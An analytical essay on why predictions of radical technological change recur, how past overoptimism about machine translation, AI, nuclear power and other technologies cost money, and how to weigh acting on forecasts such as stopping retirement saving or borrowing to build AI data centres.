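
The best-known model of these ups and downs is the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle. Expectations rise sharply to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner (2003) claimed that most technologies follow this curve. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine note in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients decide when to invest.

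The claim that technologies follow a hype cycle has done badly in tests. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) tracked breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, while many others became common without any slump. IEEE Spectrum's *Gartner to World Peak Hype for Robocars* gives examples. Wireless communication peaked on Gartner's chart in 2000, then vanished from it because most homes and businesses had it. Electric cars seemed promising a century ago, faded, and came back much later.

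Gartner now says an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the hype cycle, and that some "fall off along the way". Because of this exception, a technology that never recovers no longer contradicts the model. Expectations also have no natural unit, so analysts have some freedom in where they place a technology on the curve.

The Economist's headline suggested that AI was heading for the trough. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* looked for signs of one, such as falling investment and fewer users, and found that generative AI was still growing strongly. A slump could still come. But so few technologies follow the full curve that an observer can't infer from excitement about AI that disappointment must come next, or from disappointment that success will follow.

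### Noticing a real acceleration

Kurzweil rejects the comparison with religion and says his forecasts come from data. He has a point, because computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for more than a century, and anyone who sees that curve may independently conclude that something extraordinary lies ahead. Forecasters have also responded to events. Few people published dates for human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s, when research had disappointed them. After the release of ChatGPT, the researchers in Grace's surveys gave an earlier median date for machines that can do every task.

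On this view, a long record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against an event than it seems, because people will repeatedly predict even a real event too early. Inventors promised flying machines for centuries before 1903. But people also kept promising perpetual motion, which is impossible, so repeated failure is equally compatible with an event that never comes.

Real technological progress does not fully explain why these predictions recur either. Butler predicted mechanical successors to humanity in 1863, when the most advanced machines he could point to were watches and steam engines. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 even though computing improved more slowly than he had forecast. If he had based those dates only on the trend in computing, he should have moved them.

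### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something that researchers can look for.

| Explanation | What it implies | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Religious inheritance | Such predictions are rarer where people have no apocalyptic tradition | Geraci's comparison with Japan fits, but it is a single case |
| Fear of death | Forecasters date AI to the end of their own lives | Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern |
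| Planning fallacy | The people building AI name earlier dates than outsiders, and miss them | Fits company heads, who also have money at stake |
| Promises that raise money | Expectations follow funding and policy, and insiders are less hopeful in private | The first part fits biomass gasification |
| Real acceleration | Dates move earlier after advances and later after setbacks | Fits the surveys after 2022, but not Kurzweil |

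For AI, the effects of money and progress are hard to separate because the two usually rise together. ChatGPT was a technical advance, but it also set off a wave of publicity and investment, and either could have moved the researchers' dates. Neither explanation fits the years from 2016 to 2022 well, because investment grew several-fold and AI improved a great deal, yet the median date moved by only two years. A better test would use private forecasts, such as a company's internal plans. If insiders expect much less than they announce, the announcements are probably salesmanship. Private forecasts that match the announcements would show that insiders believe what they say, though they may still be wrong.

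It also helps to separate the claims in a prediction. Measurements can show whether AI will take over AI research, and forecasters have changed their minds as the measurements came in. But no benchmark can establish that a copy of your brain would be you, so when someone is equally sure of both claims, their confidence in the second must come from something other than data. Religious vocabulary is a less reliable sign of such confidence. National Catholic Reporter describes the language that people in Silicon Valley use about AI as increasingly religious, but these speakers may lack other words for something so large.

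### The prediction that nothing will change

People also keep predicting that life will go on much as before, and their reasons deserve the same scrutiny. First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008), a post on a religious magazine's website, quotes a journalist who asked in IEEE Spectrum why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." The conclusion may well be wrong, but the journalist was appealing to a feeling, as a believer might.

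Religion and wishful thinking can both support disbelief in predictions of transcendence. A Christian who already expects eternal life from God has a reason to reject a rival offer from engineers. In his 1950 paper, Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected it was especially common among intellectuals, who value the power of thought most highly. The observers who overestimated how long other people would take to finish tasks erred in the same direction as the AI researchers who thought in 2022 that essay-writing software was years away. Institutions that have trained thousands of people for work a machine might take over can also have a stake in things staying as they are.

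Not every forecast of modest change is of this kind. In *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) made a claim about productivity, which statisticians measure. The ordinary growth figures of 2024 and 2025 are compatible with his claim, but a sustained jump in output per hour would count against it.

Sceptics may also be seeing something real, because most years resemble the year before. This gives them an excellent record that is easy to overrate. Someone who predicted every January from 1860 that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis that year would have been right 166 times in a row, until Alpöge and Claude found their computer-checked proof in November 2026. Those correct predictions would have required no knowledge of mathematics. A sceptic who names a task that AI will not manage by a certain date takes a real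 risk of being wrong, and so learns more from being right.

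## What has overoptimism cost in the past?

Governments spent about $2.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation, on machine translation, a nuclear-powered bomber, Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American Strategic Computing Initiative. None of the four delivered what its promoters promised. In AI, disappointed funders often also cut research that later proved useful. Overoptimism was never the only cause. Fear of the Soviet Union or Japan made governments more willing to spend, and some of the later cuts had more to do with politics than with failed predictions.

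### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 words and six rules. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the linguist Leon Dostert predicted that computers might be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence". He admitted that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one, but he thought a hundred rules might be enough for scientific writing. Hutchins (2004) notes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that this small demonstration led people to expect high-quality translation soon.

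The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA wanted to read Soviet science, and spent $19.8 million on machine translation research over about ten years. That figure comes from *Language and Machines* (1966), the National Academy of Sciences report by ALPAC, the committee the agencies had asked for advice. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) puts spending on American research nearer $12–13 million, because the larger figure includes foreign work, conferences and a good deal of computer equipment. Even spending $20 million was not reckless. The government was paying about $13 million a year for translation, so research costing $2 million a year would have paid for itself by cutting that bill by 15 percent for ten years.

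But the research didn't make translation cheaper. People had to correct the computers' output, which brought the Air Force's cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The government's own translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English needs more words than Russian, but nowhere near twice as many, so machine translation still cost more. Readers of uncorrected physics translations were 21 percent slower and understood much less than readers of human translations. There was also no shortage of translators, since the service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

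ALPAC still wanted the government to fund research on language and computers. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on it, more than the agencies had been spending on average. Funders gave more weight to the negative conclusion. Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that being interested in the subject became almost shameful. Meanwhile, Canadian researchers built Météo, a system that began translating public weather forecasts in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and stock phrases, so this was a much easier goal than Dostert's, and American funders could have pursued it too.

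The report caused only part of the decline. Georgetown University's project had received no money since 1963 and Harvard's had ended in 1964, while groups in Detroit and Texas continued into the 1970s. But the early promise made the later work look worse. ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent translations of a real article and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins rightly considers this unfair, because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences chosen for it. But those sentences had also been the main evidence for Dostert's forecast.

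### The Lighthill report and a disputed winter

In 1972 respected scientists were still telling the British mathematician James Lighthill that machines might have general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was surveying AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The council had to decide on a growing number of funding applications, and the AI group in Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that Lighthill spent 39 days on the survey and charged £491.40.

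In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain. He saw little value in the research meant to connect the two, which he identified with building robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further.

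British funders and academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. One history quoted by Muehlhauser reports that the government ended its support at all but two universities. In 1982 two advisers recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the cuts had gone too far. Lighthill disagreed, claiming that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, partly by sidelining its controversial leader, Donald Michie.

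The inflated predictions gave Lighthill some of his best arguments, but they may not have decided the outcome. Agar shows that the council steered the supposedly independent survey from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) and writes that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the laboratory might have lost its funding even if nobody there had promised too much.

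Lighthill was too pessimistic about handwriting and speech recognition. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s, neural networks were reading millions of handwritten cheques a day. He was probably right about the methods and computers of 1972, but a funder who treated his judgement as permanent would have stopped supporting two of the most useful branches of AI.

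Haigh doubts that the years after the report were the first "AI winter", as popular histories describe them. The AI group of the ACM, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. American laboratories did lose some military money, because Congress had restricted the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, to work with a direct military purpose. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War, not to AI's missed deadlines. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

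Membership figures measure interest in AI, not funding for it. A field can also grow while a promising part of it loses its funding. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had severe limits, funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, so this may have been the most damaging cut of all. Still, better funding in 1970 could not have prevented all of the decades-long delay that followed, because computers were far too slow.

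### The Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ten-year plan was to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around a hundred young engineers.

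Japan's Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers based on logic programming, but hardly anyone bought the technology. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact at "probably close to zero". Bibel, a German AI researcher, did not consider this a fair test of basic research, and thought the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's targets. He considered the training of young researchers one of its main successes. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) also credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. The training was a real benefit, but Japan could have provided it without promising thinking machines.

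The reviewers also criticised the schedule. One, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought that fixed phases and milestones suited industrial development better than ten years of basic research. However, *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible plan, in which the organisers would settle the details and budget of each of three stages only after seeing the results of the previous one.

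The prediction probably cost more outside Japan than inside it. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government paid for a programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain started the Alvey programme and European governments started ESPRIT, both of which Bibel called direct consequences of the Japanese project. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the initiative's cost at an extra $1 billion over ten years, more than twice what Japan spent. The United States would have funded some of this research anyway because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so the Japanese threat cannot account for the whole sum.

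DARPA promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the plan assumed existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition advanced well, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle project at the end of 1987. Its leaders then moved the money to numerical supercomputing. General budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part.

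Private investors had meanwhile put money into rule-based expert systems. The computer maker DEC said that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, far less than the reported savings. Investors had treated DEC's success as typical, but most other companies could not find or afford such staff, and the market collapsed.

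The AI researcher Drew McDermott had described this outcome in 1984 as a worst case. He imagined that within five years the military programme would fail, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to get money. Much of this happened, and neural network researchers often called their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" instead of AI. Some of the work that lost favour was closer to success than it looked. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, which DARPA had funded, steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals.

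### Power too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in September 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to famine and much longer lives. His son and a biographer later argued that he meant fusion, which the commission was secretly working on. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that Strauss meant fission. Within days of the speech, a reporter asked Strauss about commercial power from atomic piles, which run on fission, and he repeated the forecast. This favours Wellock's reading, although Strauss may not have had any particular reactor in mind.

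No electricity company could have justified building a reactor with that phrase, because customers would have to pay for the plant and the wires even if the fuel were free. Strauss's commission had told Congress months earlier that it hoped to bring costs down to roughly those of conventional power. Companies instead acted on forecasts from manufacturers, who in the 1960s offered reactors at prices competitive with coal, and from planners who expected demand for electricity to keep doubling every ten years.

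Those forecasts were badly wrong. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their estimates, an overrun of 207 percent. In Washington State, a public power agency started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the unfinished reactors. High interest rates, new safety rules and weaker demand after the 1973 oil crisis caused much of the damage. A more cautious agency would also have failed to foresee some of these, but it might have built one reactor at a time.

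American companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and burned more coal. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. The estimate depends on a model of air pollution, but it suggests that the retreat from nuclear power led to deaths as well as financial losses.

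### The nuclear-powered bomber

In 1946 the US Air Force began work on a bomber that would be able to stay in the air for days because a nuclear reactor would heat the air in its engines. In 1948 a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that such an aircraft was probably possible and would take about fifteen years and $1 billion. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. It had run for nearly fifteen years and spent about $1 billion, close to the panel's estimate, without producing the aircraft.

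Engineers ran a jet engine on nuclear heat on the ground. They also flew a bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board, though ordinary engines powered it. Shielding was the hard part, because enough of it to protect the crew from radiation made the aircraft too heavy. Any crash could also scatter radioactive material. By 1961, long-range missiles could do the bomber's job.

Besides optimism, a false report helped keep the nuclear aircraft programme funded. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear bomber, which helped the programme's supporters. Some of the programme's research was useful elsewhere. A small reactor cooled by molten salt, built for the aircraft in 1954, led to a line of reactor research that China has recently revived. Its designers could have studied it for a power station for far less money.

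### Waiting for better climate technology

A promise can also do harm by leading people to spend too little. In "The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets" (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced international climate policy since the 1980s through five phases. Each phase stated the target differently, from stabilising the climate to limiting the rise in temperature, and had its own promised technologies, from nuclear power to machines and crops that would remove carbon dioxide from the air. They argued that these promises made it easier for governments to put off cutting emissions. New promises replaced disappointing ones, much as they did with biomass gasification.

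Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys and stores it underground, grew much more slowly than planned. In 2009 the International Energy Agency set out a plan for about 100 projects by 2020, storing some 300 million tonnes a year. Actual capacity in 2020 was about 40 million tonnes a year. The shortfall of 260 million tonnes was less than one percent of the world's annual emissions, so it did little direct harm. The harm would be much greater if governments approved coal plants because they expected to add carbon capture later.

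McLaren and Markusson could not show how often that happened. Politicians who did not want to raise fuel prices had plenty of other reasons for delay and might have used one of those instead. Their history shows that promises and delay occurred together, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with countries that heard no such promises. Optimism about climate technology has sometimes been justified. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s, faster than most official forecasts. But it fell largely because Germany, China and other countries bought large numbers of panels while they were still expensive, and governments that only waited for the price to fall did not contribute to this.

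Nordmann had approved of how the public handled global warming, but McLaren and Markusson's account suggests that imagined technologies were using up scarce attention on that issue too.

### Should people stop training radiologists?

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

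Hospitals ignored the advice. In "AI isn't replacing radiologists" (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, four percent more than a year earlier. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48 percent higher than in 2015, or about 9 percent after inflation. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had nearly 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024. In the United States, training takes at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, hospitals would have lost about a thousand new specialists a year from 2022.

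Some students took the forecast seriously. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first said that because of AI they would not consider it. The survey recorded intentions, so it doesn't show how many chose another specialty. Any who did gave up a well-paid profession with plenty of vacancies because of a bad forecast.

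Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. One study found that image analysis takes up 36 percent of a radiologist's time, and that much of the rest goes to talking with patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the image analysis, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64). Whether jobs disappeared would then depend on how many more scans doctors ordered and whether hospitals and the law still required a person to check the results, neither of which follows from a forecast of AI's accuracy.

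These figures are enough to judge the advice for someone who chose a career in 2016, but they are a poor guide for a student in 2026, who would work until the 2060s alongside much more capable AI.

### What a bubble leaves behind

Some economists think overoptimism is worth the losses it causes. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argued that each major technology since the 1770s has gone through a financial frenzy and a crash. Investors lose money, but the frenzy pays for infrastructure that everyone uses in the calmer decades that follow. Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette make a similar argument about discovery. In what they call a social bubble, enthusiasts encourage one another to take risks that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify. They studied the Apollo moon landings and, with Ryan Woodard, the Human Genome Project.

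Both of those projects reached their goals, which makes them an unrepresentative sample. The nuclear bomber also had enthusiastic backers who spent far more than the likely benefits could justify, and it never flew under nuclear power. To show that social bubbles are worthwhile, someone would have to count the failures as well as the successes.

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, one of Perez's own cases, is a better test because the amount of track built is known. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843 and about 6,000 by 1850. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but the railways stayed in use. So the first part of Perez's claim holds, since the investors who lost money had paid for something of lasting use.

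Britain may not have needed a bubble to get its railway network. Belgium's government planned its main lines in 1834 and built them without a mania. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative British network and calculated that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have done the work of the 20,000 that existed in 1914. He blamed much of the excess on rival companies and on Parliament's failure to coordinate them during the mania. Casson had the advantage of hindsight, and a cautious government might have built too little, but if he is even roughly right, about a third of the track was unnecessary.

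The defence also depends on how long the assets last. Trains still use many of the routes from the 1840s. The AI boom of the 1980s left expensive workstations, designed for the programming language Lisp, that ordinary computers soon outperformed. Present spending on AI pays for both chips, which will be out of date within years, and power lines, which could be useful for decades.

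## How should people decide when a radical prediction may be right?

People can act on a prediction that turns out to be false, as the backers of the nuclear-powered bomber did, or dismiss one that turns out to be true. These two mistakes rarely do equal harm, so it can make sense to prepare for something unlikely, or to carry on as before even when a great change is more likely than not.

Suppose a prediction has a probability p of being true. Let B be the cost of believing it if it is false, and D the cost of dismissing it if it is true. Acting on the prediction has the lower expected cost when pD is greater than (1 − p)B, that is, when

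p > B/(B + D).

If acting on a false prediction would do as much harm as dismissing a true one, people should act once the prediction is more likely than not. If dismissing a true prediction would do nine times as much harm, a 10 percent chance is enough.

### Should anyone stop saving for retirement?

Imagine a 45-year-old American who sees a 20 percent chance that AI will make savings irrelevant within 20 years. This person has $50,000 a year to spend and could save $6,000 of it. At a return of 4 percent a year after inflation, saving until 65 would provide about $13,100 a year from then until 85. The only other income would be Social Security, the American state pension, which pays the average retired worker $24,852 a year, according to Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’*

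Someone who saves spends 12 percent less for 20 years. If savings still matter after that, someone who has none spends 35 percent less for the next 20 years. We can compare these losses by assuming that a given percentage change in spending matters equally at every income. The yearly loss from saving is then ln(50/44), or 0.128, and the yearly loss from having no savings is ln(38.0/24.9), or about 0.425. Someone who wrongly stops saving avoids the smaller loss but suffers the larger one, for a net loss of 0.297 a year.

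| Choice | Cost if savings still matter (80%) | Cost if savings become irrelevant (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 0 | 0.128 | 0.026 |
| Don't save | 0.297 | 0 | 0.238 |

The expected loss from not saving is nine times the expected loss from saving. Saving remains the better choice until the chance that savings will become irrelevant passes 70 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent should still save, even though they expect savings to become irrelevant, because a poor old age is much worse than a slightly tighter budget.

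The answer changes if being wrong would do a different amount of harm. Someone with the same earnings might be sure to inherit enough to have $80,000 a year from age 65, including Social Security. Another $13,100 would help this person little, so the threshold falls to 16 percent. If the prediction has a 20 percent chance of being right, they should spend the money, even though savings will probably still matter.

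The prediction should affect the first person's plans too. If they could choose how much to save, the same assumptions imply that they should save just under a fifth less given a 20 percent chance of irrelevance.

Starting to save late is also expensive. Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* notes that by the time people know what rent and care will cost them in retirement, they may have few working years left. In the example, someone who waited until 55 would have to save about $14,900 a year to build up the same sum. A saver who turns out to have been too cautious can still spend the money.

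Elon Musk gave the opposite advice in January 2026 on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He added, "It won't matter." HousingWire also quotes his reason: "If any of the things that we said are true ..."

"Any" is far too weak a condition, because the conversation also covered solar power and satellites, and solar power could become very cheap without lowering anyone's rent. In the transcript published by Singju Post, Musk also predicted both a "universal high income" and social unrest, and people would want savings during unrest. On 29 October he wrote that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super-intelligent abundance", leaving out the "if" he had used in January. Nordmann had complained that such conditions tend to disappear.

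Musk would also lose almost nothing by being wrong. Rogelberg (2026) reports that he became the world's first trillionaire in June, when his company SpaceX sold shares to the public. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough savings to cover three months' expenses.

Some pessimists have also stopped saving. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50 percent. Extinction would make savings useless, just as abundance would, so the 70 percent threshold from the example still applies. For the person in that example, a chance only slightly above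 50 percent would not justify stopping, though Soares's finances may be different.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that even someone who saw an 80 percent chance of dying within two years would need a plan for the other 20 percent. The plan can be cheap when the deadline is so short. The 45-year-old could stop saving for two years and then reach the original total by saving about $970 more a year. Another commenter raised the possibility of a "permanent underclass". If machines took most jobs and governments did not distribute the gains, people who owned stock would still have an income, and savings would matter more than they do now.

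### Borrowing to build data centres

Technology companies are betting much more on rapid progress. Five of them plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion.

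Without SpaceX, the total is nearly three times what it was two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that these four companies' planned capital spending for the year grew from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Analysts expect $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a note from the bank Jefferies reported in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

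The companies have evidence of real demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and revenue at Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48 percent. A company that builds too little may permanently lose customers to rivals. Its managers can therefore have good reason to build even if they doubt the boldest forecasts, but if managers at every company reason this way, the industry may build too much.

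The companies used to pay for such investments from their own earnings. But in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle invested $556.9 billion, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* reports that this was the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011.

On 26 November the Bank of England warned that heavy borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the companies with the largest data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. Share prices still looked "stretched" and depended heavily on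 AI producing the expected profits.

Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that these companies' exposure exceeds $4 trillion, including commitments such as leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt in their accounts. The financing is circular partly because chip makers fund their own customers. For example, Nvidia plans to invest $3 billion in Meta's latest share sale, and AMD plans to invest $1 billion.

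If the bet fails, some of the losses will fall on people who never chose to make it. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* reports that in July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points. The boom could also raise borrowing costs for everyone else. In July, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. By November, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank thought AI companies' borrowing needs might be large enough to push up interest rates worldwide.

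Debt also makes the date of a prediction much more important. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6 percent to buy chips that last five years. It has to earn $23.7 billion a year from them to repay the loan. If customers arrive two years late, only three years are left, and it has to earn $42 billion a year. If it can't, its lenders could lose heavily, even if the forecast was wrong only about the date.

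Investors have become warier. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large companies to announce a spending cut within six months. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* compares this with PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget. Both groups could be right, because customers can keep buying more while suppliers expand capacity even faster.

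### Careers and government policy

In January Musk also predicted that within about three years robots would be able to do the jobs of doctors and surgeons and would outnumber them, Fortune (2026) reports. An American who started medical school in autumn 2026 would finish training in 2033 at the earliest, so if Musk is right, the degree would be obsolete before the student graduated.

A student who enrolls and finds in 2029 that Musk was right will have lost some tuition and about two and a half years, while one who stays away because of a false forecast may lose a whole career, as some people discouraged from entering radiology may have. It is usually better to start the course and reconsider each year, though this is less clear for students who have to borrow heavily.

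Data on AI at work are only a partial guide to choosing a career. Gulf News describes a study of 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Less experienced agents gained more. We cannot tell from this productivity gain whether their employer will raise pay, answer customers faster or leave positions unfilled when people leave.

Governments face the same choice about pensions on a larger scale. The trustees of Social Security expect its retirement fund to run out at the end of 2032, after which the program could pay only 78 percent of benefits. A government that counted on an AI boom to fill the gap would be following the advice Musk gives households. If it raised taxes instead and the boom came, it could cut them again.

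Governments that assume slow progress risk having no plans for sudden job losses or AI-driven cyberattacks. Some policies allow for either fast or slow progress. New York State has paused approvals of very large new data centres for one year, which limits overbuilding and is easy to reverse, although some projects may move elsewhere in the meantime. The Bank of England's position is harder to judge because, on the day of its November warning, it also proposed lowering British banks' capital requirements, which would free about £100 billion for lending. That capital is meant to absorb losses, including any from a collapse in AI. The Bank considers British banks strong enough, but the proposal would leave them less protected if that judgment is wrong.

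### When dismissal was the mistake

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He was alarmed to find them discussing the dangers of AI more than global poverty, and wrote an article criticising them. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews), he now writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

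Matthews had reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were worse at forecasting, or less interested in it, than he had assumed. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. Some of the people he met later did influential work. Chris Olah helped found the study of how neural networks work internally, and Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's AI, Claude.

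Matthews does not try to estimate the harm done by dismissing radical predictions. If articles like his had persuaded Olah and others to work on something else, researchers would probably understand AI systems less well today, and more money in 2026 could not fully replace ten years of their work.

But the people Matthews names are not a fair sample of those who made radical predictions, because people who became prominent are easier to remember than people whose bets failed. He acknowledges one group that did badly, the 1990s futurists called Extropians. He also has some interest in this conclusion, because his current employer, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds work on AI risk.

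A simple calculation shows how much one success should raise trust in a forecaster. Suppose that one forecaster in five has insight and gets half of all bold predictions right, while the others get one in ten right by luck. A bold prediction from an unknown forecaster then has an 18 percent chance of being right. After one success, the chance that the forecaster has insight rises from 20 to 56 percent, and the chance that their next bold prediction is right rises to 32 percent. That prediction is still probably wrong, but a 32 percent chance is enough to justify a small precaution.

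A forecaster's past success should count for less if the next prediction concerns a different subject. Matthews notes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted AI progress in 2025 very accurately but expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. He also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with predicting in 2024 that AI investment would reach $520 billion in 2026, a figure it has exceeded. That forecast was partly about what investors would believe, so its success doesn't show that they will get their money back.

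James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, suggests a harsher rule, that one absurd premise may make a whole scenario absurd. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he discusses *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*. In its preferred scenario, economic growth reaches 50 percent in 2032 and then averages 100 percent a year until 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. Pethokoukis considers this impossible, partly because the public would never accept it. His doubts about the economics are reasonable, but his rule would also discard the scenario's technical claims, which he has reason to take seriously because he thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

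### Acting before the answer is known

People can start by giving less weight to claims from those who profit when others believe them. Suppose a robot maker has a 90 percent chance of predicting abundance if it is coming and an 80 percent chance if it is not. Someone who thought abundance was 20 percent likely should raise that estimate only to 22 percent after hearing the prediction. An engineer with nothing to sell might also have a 90 percent chance of predicting abundance if it is coming, but only a 30 percent chance if it is not. The engineer's prediction should then raise the estimate from 20 to 43 percent.

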